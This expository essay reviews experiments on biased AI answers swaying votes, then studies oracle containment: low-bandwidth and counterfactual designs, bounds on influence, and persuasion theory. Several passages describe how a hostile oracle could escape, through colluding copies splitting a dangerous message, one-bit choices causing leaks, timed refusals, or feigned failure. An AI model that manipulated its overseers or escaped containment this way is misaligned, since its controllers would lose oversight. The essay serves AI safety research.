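Repetition can add to the effect. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* used the same simulated assistant and exposed 318 people to biased answers. The total increase in votes for the favoured candidate was 72.1% after the first exposure, 91.2% after the second and 98.6% after the third. An increase of 98.6% would take a candidate from half the votes to almost all of them.

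The assistant's answers contained factual claims, so they were not completely bare. Another experiment by Epstein and colleagues tested something closer to a bare verdict, a box above balanced search results stating that one candidate was better, with a few critical or flattering phrases. Votes for that candidate rose by 38.6%, although people's ratings of how much they liked and trusted the candidates did not change significantly. The effect was much smaller among people who noticed the bias (12.5%) than among those who did not (44.4%).

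Real voters usually know more about the candidates and hear from more than one source, so the effects are probably smaller outside the laboratory. But a short answer can still do harm, especially when people have no other information.

### When people can check a reason

The strongest case for fuller answers is that people can check them. Suppose a system wrongly reports that a patient does not have a blood clot. If the output is only "no clot", the doctor can only compare it with her own judgement and the system's reputation. If the output is "no clot, because neither leg is swollen", she can look at the patient's legs and see that the reason is false. A colleague or an auditor could also find the mistake in the records later. With a bare verdict, they might need a scan to find it, and the doctor is less likely to order one after reading that there is no clot.

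Whether a reason protects her depends on how often she checks it. Suppose she follows a false bare verdict with probability f. When the system adds a false reason, she follows the verdict with probability a if she doesn't check the reason, and with probability b if she does. If she checks a share k of the reasons, she follows the false verdict with probability

(1 − k)a + kb.

Provided that a is greater than b, the reason therefore makes her safer when

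k > (a − f) / (a − b).

For example, if f is 40%, a is 55% and b is 5%, she has to check more than 30% of the reasons. Below that rate, the harm from persuasion outweighs the benefit of checking. She can realistically check often if it takes only a quick glance at the patient's legs, but not if the reason given is that the patient resembles thousands of others in a private database.

Mishra and colleagues cite a similar argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations are useful mainly when they help people verify an answer. The explanations in the used-car experiment did not help people recognise wrong advice, perhaps because they described how the AI had judged the price but added no new evidence about the car.

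Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of explanations depended on the task. In one experiment, 80 people in four groups of 20 answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| What participants saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
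|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people both to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. In the used-car experiment, neither explanations nor separate assessments did both. People who saw the AI's explanations were also more accurate than the AI alone. The explanations probably helped because everything needed to check a logical argument is on the page. But the experts' explanations were far less helpful, so the way an explanation is written must matter too. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

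Explanations did not improve people's accuracy on visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

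In a separate test of the puzzles with 20 people per group, people who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The groups did not differ significantly and saw answers from different AI models, so this is weak evidence that the explanations made mistakes harder to notice. There is also no sign that the explanations helped people find mistakes.

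### Reasons chosen to mislead

A system's owner who wants to deceive people can choose reasons that prove true when checked. The system can truthfully report that the patient's legs are not swollen but omit her recent surgery, which raises the risk of a clot. The doctor checks the stated reason, finds it true and trusts the wrong verdict even more. The owner could also use facts that would take hours to verify.

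Another tactic is to give too many reasons to check. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, the AI made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate. Few people would check all 22, even though they could have checked any one of them.

An explanation may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's computation. A doctor can check whether a leg is swollen without a faithful explanation, but that check would not reveal that the clinic's owner had set up the system to avoid expensive scans.

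A hospital could limit these tactics by deciding in advance what evidence the system must give. For every "no clot", it might require the measurements of both legs, the result of a standard blood test and any recent surgery. The doctor would have a few facts to check, and the owner could not choose which ones to mention. None of these experiments tested such a format, and it works only when the important facts are known in advance and easy to verify. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant, nobody can yet check a forecast that he will commit a crime. An eloquent explanation is likely to make such a forecast more persuasive without making its errors easier to find.

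## Oracles that may answer only from a short list

Some researchers want to restrict the output of AI systems far more capable than people. In this field, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. An oracle with no money, tools or internet access can't carry out a harmful plan by itself, but it can still affect the world through people who act on its answers. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discusses this problem, and Bostrom returned to oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A capable oracle might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes or give advice whose side effects eventually lead to its release. In informal role-playing games, people who played a confined AI often persuaded another player to let them out, but uncontrolled games between people are weak evidence about AI.

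In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and chooses whichever answer brings it the most reward. It gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that could say anything would always give such an answer. They reason that a design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems. They propose two designs, one that limits the answers the oracle can give and another that changes how it is rewarded.

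### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle must pick each answer from a short list fixed in advance. Its designers write the list and leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow any message shorter than that. They don't need to know what a dangerous message would contain, but they need a good estimate of its length, and it is not obvious how they would get one.

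The designers then define a reward for a single answer. Suppose the list L contains companies, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. If r(o) is the final rank of the company the oracle named, the reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. With 1,000 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.9 for naming the one that comes 101st and 0 for naming the worst.

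Finally, the designers give the oracle its reward and end the episode before they ask another question. An episode is the period that counts towards the oracle's reward. If the oracle cared about its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of answers that were each safe alone but together led to its escape.

The reward can also depend on human judgement. For example, a funder might ask which of a list of research projects to support. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This lets people ask questions that have no agreed right answer. However, if the projects are judged after a year, the oracle has a reason to choose whichever one will look best at that point.

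Much depends on whether the oracle cares about only one answer. In the discussion below *Oracle paper*, the online announcement of the two designs, a reader asked why anyone should assume that it does. Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can define that reward to cover a single episode. But defining a reward that way doesn't guarantee that the trained system will pursue only that reward. Rubi and Johannes call this single-answer focus "myopia" in their 2023 post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They think many training methods might produce it by default, but they know of no way to make it more likely.

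### Safe answers that combine into a dangerous one

Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle then chooses from 32 messages that the designers consider safe. But the two messages can combine into 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and the designers have no assurance that every pair is safe.

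The same thing can happen with medicines. A pharmacist might check 32 drugs and find each safe, but a patient who takes two of them together could still be poisoned.

The two oracles can exploit this without communicating. If the designers can check the answer only when they have both halves, neither oracle gets its reward until both have answered. Each can then supply half of a dangerous message and expect the other to supply the rest, since both would gain from being released. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems in general, and particularly about multiple instances of the same AI, which are likely to share goals.

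Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to finish with the first oracle before starting the second. The designers check the first half of the answer, give the first oracle its reward and shut it down, so it gains nothing from what happens later. This works only if they can verify the first half by itself, so the method best suits questions whose parts can be checked separately. For instance, the designers could ask which factory has a fault, inspect that factory, and then ask which machine is responsible.

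Even then, the second list needs a fresh check. The second oracle may have access to the first answer, and a message that is safe alone might be dangerous as a continuation of it. The same applies to a single oracle that answers a long series of questions, because its readers remember its earlier answers.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that an oracle might reason that similar oracles in the past probably thought as it does. If it gives an answer that helps all later oracles escape, that is evidence that earlier ones did the same, and that one of them may be about to release it. Its answer wouldn't cause the release, but the oracle might still choose that answer if it treats evidence of a good outcome as a reason to act. Ending the episode early doesn't rule this out.

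### Answers that make themselves true

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they know whether it is right, so the answer can affect the outcome. If a trusted oracle names a company as next week's best performer, investors may buy its shares and push up the price. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction self-fulfilling if it matches what the forecaster believes about the outcome after making it.

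In the example below, three companies' shares would rise by different amounts if the oracle gave no answer. The last two columns show how much each would rise if the oracle named it.

| Company | No answer | Named, small effect | Named, large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4.5% | 9% |
| B | 3% | 3.5% | 8% |
| C | 1% | 1.5% | 6% |

If being named adds half a percentage point, A wins whichever option the oracle names. If it adds five points, any option the oracle names will win, so its answer determines the winner instead of predicting it. For example, naming C would raise it from 1% to 6%, above A's 4% and B's 3%.

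Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which the oracle's answer doesn't change which answer is best. They call such questions "top answer preserving" and define them by the condition

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)).

Each side is the answer o′ with the highest expected reward, on the left when the oracle has given a blank answer, ∅, and on the right when it has answered normally. The question about shares meets this condition when the effect of being named is small but not when it is large. Before asking, someone has to estimate how strongly people will react to the answer, which may be hardest for the questions on which they trust the oracle most.

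A short list limits how many outcomes the oracle can choose between, but one of them can still be disastrous. Suppose the question is whether a bank will fail this month. If the oracle says "yes", depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it says "no", they stay calm and the bank survives. Either answer would earn the full reward, so one bit is enough for the oracle to choose whether the bank fails.

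The reward can also favour one outcome over another. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that a forecaster scored on accuracy does better when events are easier to predict. Hudson borrows an example with two possible actions from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. If the actions are medical treatments, treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. The oracle predicts the result of each, and the doctor picks the one with the better prediction. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

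If the oracle is honest, the doctor picks A and the average score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it falsely says that A cures only 20%, the doctor picks B and the average score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The oracle gains by steering the doctor to B, the worse treatment, because failure is easier to predict with B. The doctor never learns that the figure for A was false, because nobody receives A. Coarser answers would not prevent this, since the oracle needs only one bit to name B as the better treatment.

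Hudson's remedy is to use two or more oracles and subtract the average score of the others from each one's own. If the doctor picks a more predictable treatment, all the scores rise together and the gain cancels out. Hudson proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between treatments, the doctor then picks the best one whenever no oracle can gain by changing only its own predictions. In a simple simulated environment, training with this adjusted score improved both predictions and decisions, and could eliminate manipulation that a model had already learned. However, the proof assumes that these scores are the oracles' only incentive. If escape would bring each of them the maximum reward, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, they would again have a reason to cooperate.

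### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets the oracle say anything but rewards it only when nobody reads the answer. After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to hide the answer, which happens only rarely. If people are going to read it, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down first. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

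R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest average score by giving its true expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)². If a profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 scores −25, while an answer of 10 scores −50 on average.

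The oracle's best answer is therefore E(F | E), the value it expects F to have if nobody sees the answer. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer. This reward rule also rules out self-fulfilling answers, because a hidden answer can't influence events.

To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was hidden, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When the prediction was public, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 instead made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the network predicted 6.

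The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public predictions did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would have made if nobody had seen the predictions. By then, actual profits after a public prediction were 30% higher than predicted for every company except the one with no profit. For the company that would have made 6, the self-fulfilling prediction was 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

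This experiment confirms that the training method teaches a network to predict the hidden case. It provides little evidence about safety, because the network could not plan or escape, and each company had only one self-fulfilling prediction, so the network could not choose among several.

A forecast of what would happen without the forecast is sometimes what people need. A city deciding whether to evacuate wants to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody received a warning. Such a forecast is less useful to a company deciding whether to publish a profit forecast. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that someone who has read such a forecast is no longer in the world it describes.

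The design also has practical drawbacks. The automatic system can score an answer only if it can measure the outcome. For example, an oracle can't learn whether a treatment works unless someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Learning is also slow. If the system hides 1% of answers, it needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples.

People who aren't shown an answer will be tempted to ask again. If they ask a second oracle, the first one is predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer, and self-fulfilling predictions become possible again. Rubi and Johannes describe two AI companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts the price on the assumption that nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other's, so the predictions settle only at a self-fulfilling price. Preventing this would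 take an agreement among all the oracles' users.

A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle could assume people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that if the chance of hiding one answer is ε, the chance of hiding n in a row is only εⁿ. If ε is 1%, the chance of hiding three in a row is one in a million, and the predictions would describe a world of frustrated users.

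*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version that doesn't require hiding any real answers. The oracle models an imaginary world in which people always see a blank screen, chooses the answer that best predicts that world, and shows it to real people. This avoids waiting for the rare cases in which an answer is hidden, but the oracle must now predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having seen them do so. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would tell them no more about the current question than a blank screen. This version still has the problem of the second oracle.

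### Motive and means

The low-bandwidth oracle has less means to manipulate people, while the counterfactual oracle has no motive to, if the design works.

| | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | A short, fixed list | Any length |
| When it earns a reward | After any answer | Only after a hidden answer |
| What it predicts | What happens when people read the answer | What happens when nobody does |
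| Self-fulfilling answers | Possible | Impossible, unless people consult another oracle |
| What the designers must get right | Which answers are safe | What the oracle cares about |

The last row is probably the most important. Ordinary software can reject any answer that isn't on a list, regardless of the oracle's intelligence or goals, but no simple check can show that an oracle's only goal is to earn rewards for hidden answers. If training has given a counterfactual oracle some other goal, the design offers no protection when answers are unlimited, but a short list still restricts what the oracle can do.

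Designers could combine the two methods by hiding some answers at random and requiring every answer to come from a short list. If one safeguard failed, the other would remain, but the design would have the drawbacks of both, including slow learning and the loss of most of what a detailed answer could offer.

### The 2019 contest

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to the two kinds of oracle. The announcement, *Contest*, required entrants to explain how long each episode would last and how the oracle would get its reward by its end. Armstrong published the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*.

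Two entries shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth questions. In one, by the user William_S, people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI, and the oracle picks one. They spend some time on that line and on another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. A choice among 100 lines carries at most 6.6 bits. The task suits the design because people write the list themselves and an unhelpful answer wastes only some of their time.

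In the other winning entry, by Wei Dai, the oracle names a place where the police can find evidence of the most serious crime under way or being planned. They search there, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. Dai himself describes the result as a minimally intrusive police state. The list of possible answers is long because it covers locations worldwide. Dividing the Earth's land into squares 10 metres across gives about 1.5 trillion squares, so naming one takes about 40 bits. That is eight times the limit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's 5-bit example, although a location is much less expressive than free text of the same length.

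Dai also won the $350 prize for counterfactual questions. One of his ideas was to have the oracle predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum if nobody saw its answer. Researchers could then read their own future work early. The answers would look like ordinary human writing, but other participants soon asked what would happen if an AI had written some of those posts.

This concern led to the contest's most serious objection, which earned a user called cousin_it $150. Suppose people ask a counterfactual oracle what message they would send back to themselves after a week without its answer. During that week they may consult other oracles that look another week ahead, and the message may include what they learn. A chain of such predictions could carry information back from decades in the future. If a hostile AI takes over at any point in that future, it can write dishonest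 messages, and every oracle in the chain, though honest, will pass them back by predicting them accurately.

Participants found a partial fix, which is for people to stop using oracles for N days whenever the system hides an answer that looks N days ahead. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI could still arise within those N days. Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder form of the problem. When people ask which course of action will have the best results, the oracle has a reason to recommend against any action that would stop a hostile AI from appearing, if that AI would give the oracle its maximum reward.

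Other objections concerned reasoning from incentives in general. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that showing that an oracle has no incentive to manipulate people is not enough, because safety depends on which systems training selects. Another participant pointed out that an oracle that pursues only its own reward could be nearly indistinguishable in tests from one that also pursues its copies' rewards. The difference might appear only when the copies had a chance to cooperate.

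### Systems that report only probabilities

The most developed recent proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for Scientist AI's central part, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. A surrounding program can release or withhold the estimate.

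The safety argument for this system depends on the AI's motives rather than on short answers, so the design is closer to the counterfactual oracle than to the low-bandwidth one. Earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain an AI that already had goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop them. Its answers are percentages, which are fairly short, but users can ask about any statement they can put into words, and the system can also show the intermediate claims behind its estimate.

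They rely on two main measures. The first is to record most training text as claims that someone made. The system learns that a certain author wrote "X", and must estimate separately whether X is true. This is meant to stop it from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions. The second is that developers never reward the system, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people read its answers.

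A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. The harm estimates come from the same predictor, so a predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get past its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues address this with the bound

Pr[training produces a dangerous predictor] ≤ C × R.

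R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors would almost never produce. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that rewards harmful consequences. The second claim seems more open to dispute, since it depends on training not favouring dangerous predictors by accident. The bound also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between predictors. The last omission matters because interaction between oracles causes the problems in both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs.

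Scientist AI handles self-fulfilling answers by having its predictor estimate what would happen if the system released each possible answer, rather than by assuming that nobody will read them. If several answers would come true once released, the surrounding program chooses between them by written rules that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. This takes the choice away from the AI, but someone still has to write the rules.

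Heitzig would remove that choice by having the oracle report a range. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure come true. Heitzig's rule selects the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however readers narrow it down. Under some simplifying assumptions, this is the interval between the probability with no forecast and the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasts would reach from there. If the startup had a 40% chance with no forecast, repeated forecasts would fall to 10%, and the oracle would report "10% to 40%". A variant of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling value would give 10% to 90%.

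This is a form of coarsening, but Heitzig explicitly aims to remove the oracle's choice rather than its influence. The narrower range might still discourage investors from a startup that could have reached 90%, and the wider one gives them very little information. The method also requires the system to predict how people will react to each possible range, which is difficult because people who read messages about faces seemed to respond to the edge of a range and ignore the rest.

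No published work seems to test either of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs on a current AI model. They tested the counterfactual oracle on the small network that predicted company profits. Armstrong later simulated both designs with very simple programs that predicted a single number. A program limited to 11 answers never gave the cheating answer that a program with 101 answers settled on, but only because that answer wasn't on the shorter list. Hudson's results come from a toy environment, Heitzig's work is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues specify what their training data must look like but don't give a finished method for producing it.

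Some tests would be fairly easy to run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model tends to name simple experiments, it may be choosing futures that are easy to predict. Repeating the test with only two permitted answers could show whether a short list reduces this tendency or just makes it harder to see.

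## How much influence fits into a few bits

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits the harm it can do. If the list has m answers, the chance of a bad outcome is at most m times what it would be if someone drew an answer at random. This limit holds however intelligent or hostile the oracle is, and designers don't have to guess the length of the shortest dangerous message. But the limit is low only when random answers are very safe. In many ordinary decisions they are not, and a manipulator may then need only a single bit.

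### The m-fold bound

Let h₁ be the probability of a bad outcome if people receive answer 1 and believe that the oracle chose it, h₂ the probability for answer 2, and so on. If someone draws the answer at random, the risk is the average:

r = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m) / m.

The most dangerous answer cannot be riskier than all the answers added together, so

max h_i ≤ h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m = m × r.

The bound holds even if the oracle has information that people lack, such as which answer is dangerous today, because the inequality is true in every possible situation and therefore on average.

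Suppose that a random answer, or a random sequence of answers, leads to disaster once in 10,000 times.

| Output | Possible messages | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 0.02% |
| One of 1,024 answers | 1,024 | About 10% |
| 13 linked yes-or-no answers | 8,192 | About 82% |
| 20 linked yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | No guarantee |

With a random-answer risk of 1 in 10,000, each extra bit doubles the ceiling on the risk, which reaches 100% before the fourteenth bit. Answers are linked if their effects can combine. If the designers could be sure that 20 one-bit answers, each with that same random-answer risk, were not linked, the total risk would be at most 20 × 0.02%, or 0.4%. Ending the episode after each answer would provide this limit if it kept the answers from being linked.

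The actual risk reaches the ceiling only when all of it comes from one possible message. Suppose a laboratory door opens with a code of 20 ones and zeros, and a machine enters the oracle's 20 answers as the code. Random answers would open the door about once in a million attempts, while an oracle that had the code would open it every time.

Designers could in principle measure r by giving people random answers and letting them think the oracle had chosen the answers, since people would ignore answers they knew were random. But to be 95% confident that r is below 1 in 10,000, designers would need about 30,000 trials without a bad outcome. For anything really dangerous, they will have to estimate r by judgement.

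### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a closely related result about AI systems that choose actions. An AI that always takes the action with the highest score may choose one that scores well for a terrible reason. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives the example of reducing cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top share q of the distribution.

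No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected cost therefore can't rise by more than that factor either:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / q.

A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of actions can cause at most 10 times as much expected harm as sampling from the base distribution, and one that chooses from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. This is the m-fold bound in another form. An oracle that picks one of 100 answers raises the probability of that answer from 1% to 100%, so its potential for harm has the same limit as that of a quantilizer that uses the top 1%. Both have about 6.6 bits of choice. Unlike a list, a quantilizer protects people only if it ranks the actions and randomises as its designers intended.

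MIRI also describes two weaknesses of quantilizers that apply to short lists. They do badly in repeated games. Someone who chooses from the top 10% on two successive days can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely, because the two factors of 10 multiply, as happens with linked answers. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The expected harm from the base distribution is then already high, so a limit of 10 times that harm is not a useful guarantee.

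### When random answers are safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which random behaviour is safe and catastrophes result from competence. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, and an AI that makes random changes to an energy grid's software would need considerable skill even to get one accepted. The paper proves that, under these conditions, a capable enough AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces something valuable.

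But even a random answer can lead to purposeful action, because competent people carry it out. If a general asks "Shall we launch?" and obeys the answer, a random answer will start a war half the time. The bound for a yes-or-no answer is then 2 × 50% = 100%, which rules out nothing. Long strings of random text are mostly harmless because most of them are gibberish. People can act on every option in a short, sensible list, so making answers more useful also makes random answers more dangerous.

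Simon Fischer's 2024 proposal, *How to safely use an optimizer*, relies on dangerous outputs being rare. An untrusted oracle searches for any output that is good enough for some purpose. Before it starts, people add an arbitrary condition, inspired by blockchain puzzles, that only a random fraction of outputs can meet. Suppose a billion outputs are good enough and 100 of them are dangerous. If the condition keeps one output in 100 million, about ten should remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is about one in a million. The oracle then has very few outputs to choose from, even though each might be thousands of words long.

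Commenters on Fischer's post debated what a bit of choice can do. Gwern, a well-known writer on AI, objected that dangerous outputs may not be rare. His example is a long plan for curing cancer that uses a database program with an insecure default password. Nobody notices, and within a day outsiders have copied the oracle. The flaw is an omission that many human programmers have made, and the plan contains nothing malicious. A hostile oracle with just one bit of choice could pick the insecure database over an equally respectable secure one and make the leak almost certain.

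Another commenter replied that this is worth more than one bit. Choosing between two complete plans is different from choosing the one detail that matters. Suppose half of all good plans use the insecure database. If the oracle must choose between two plans drawn at random, at least one is insecure 75% of the time. If it can set the database in every plan, it can make the plan insecure 100% of the time. The commenter is right about how to count, but this doesn't help much here because a 75% risk is still high. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk from choosing between two plans would be only 0.02%.

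Fischer answered that people could prevent such leaks by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different computer. But he accepted that his method suits only modest goals, for which most good-enough outputs would not release the oracle.

### Silence, timing and questions

The bound counts every message people can distinguish, including those the designers forgot. One of Fischer's commenters pointed out that an oracle's refusal to answer is also a message, and wondered whether a kilobyte of such refusals would be enough to take over the world. A kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions at one bit per question.

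The timing of an answer can add many more possible messages. An oracle that can say "yes" or "no" in any minute of an hour has 120 messages to choose from, instead of two. If a random answer carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the ceiling on the risk from a chosen answer rises from 0.02% to 1.2%. A simple remedy is to release every answer after the same fixed delay.

Refusals are harder to deal with because people react to them. With Fischer's method, they might start with a very strict condition and relax it each time the oracle finds nothing. A deceptive oracle could pretend to find nothing until the condition was loose enough to allow a dangerous output. Fischer agreed that this would be quite dangerous.

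The choice of questions also influences decisions. An oracle's early answers can affect what people ask later, so a safety estimate has to cover every sequence of questions that could result, not just the answers to a planned set. If people let the oracle suggest questions, those suggestions are free text, so limiting its answers to yes or no does little to limit its influence. The person asking also has influence, which counting the oracle's bits doesn't measure. A clinic's owner who permits only the question "Is it pneumonia?" can prevent blood clots from being considered even if every answer is honest.

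### The prosecutor's test

The m-fold bound treats people as a source of risk and makes no assumptions about how they reason. Economists have studied the opposite case, in which the reader is perfectly rational and knows that someone is trying to influence her, and found that one bit can still have a large effect.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Everyone knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must by law report the result honestly.

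His best choice is a test with two results. Out of 1,000 defendants, it flags all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict everyone flagged.

| Investigation | Convictions per 1,000 | Correct verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 700 |
| Fully accurate test | 300 | 1,000 |
| Prosecutor's best test | 600 | 700 |

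The prosecutor's test raises convictions from 0% to 60% without making the judge's verdicts any more accurate. She can't do better than follow its result, even though she knows how the test works and why he chose it.

A more detailed report would not get him more convictions. At least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, and there are only 300 guilty defendants, so she will never convict more than 600. If the share of cases in which an action is right is p, and the reader acts only when the probability reaches T, then

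share of cases in which she acts ≤ p / T.

If the judge required 90% certainty to convict, the prosecutor could win a conviction in at most 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%, of cases. Limiting him to one bit would not lower that maximum further.

The m-fold bound also holds here but isn't much use. If the judge obeyed a random verdict, she would convict an innocent person in 35% of cases, so the bound for a two-message system is 70%.

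The problem with the test is the information it leaves out. An auditor would have trouble finding fault with it because its messages are perfectly calibrated. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty and none of the others are, exactly as the judge believes.

Real judges don't weigh evidence perfectly, and this can help or hurt the prosecutor. In Grether's formula, a judge with an α of 2 overrates the test's evidence. The prosecutor could flag 65% of innocent defendants and she would still convict everyone he flagged, for a conviction rate of about 76%. If her α were 0.5, she would underrate the evidence, so he could flag only 18% of innocent defendants and the conviction rate would be about 43%.

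### A track record in place of a promise

This result depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor chooses the test openly, before he knows the outcome, and can't change or hide the outcome afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings. US law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register trials in advance, and some organisations keep to their procedures to protect their reputation.

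Users of an AI system rarely know the rule it follows. They usually know its record instead, for instance that half of the defendants it flagged turned out to be guilty. If the system keeps following the same rule, its record can take the place of a promise to do so. Freezing the software and publishing its error rates would make the system more trustworthy in one sense, but would also supply the commitment that the prosecutor's strategy needs.

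Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can't commit to a way of reporting never gains more than one who can. The 60% limit therefore applies even to a prosecutor who can lie, provided the judge understands how he behaves, but not if she trusts an outdated record. If software she had come to trust suddenly flagged everyone, she would convict all 1,000 defendants until she learned that only 30% of them were guilty, which she might never learn in criminal cases.

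*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a case in between, in which a central bank's report is sometimes official and sometimes whatever a political leader wants, and the firm reading it can't tell which. Suppose the prosecutor's result is likewise genuine with probability x, and otherwise he flags the defendant regardless. If x is 80%, he can choose a test that flags only 2 in 7 innocent people. Adding the false flags brings the share of innocent people flagged back to 3 in 7, so the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. The prosecutor can keep the conviction rate at 60% in this way until x falls to 4/7, or about 57%. Below that, the rate drops straight to zero, because fewer than half of the flagged defendants are guilty whatever test he picks, and a judge who knows x ignores the flags.

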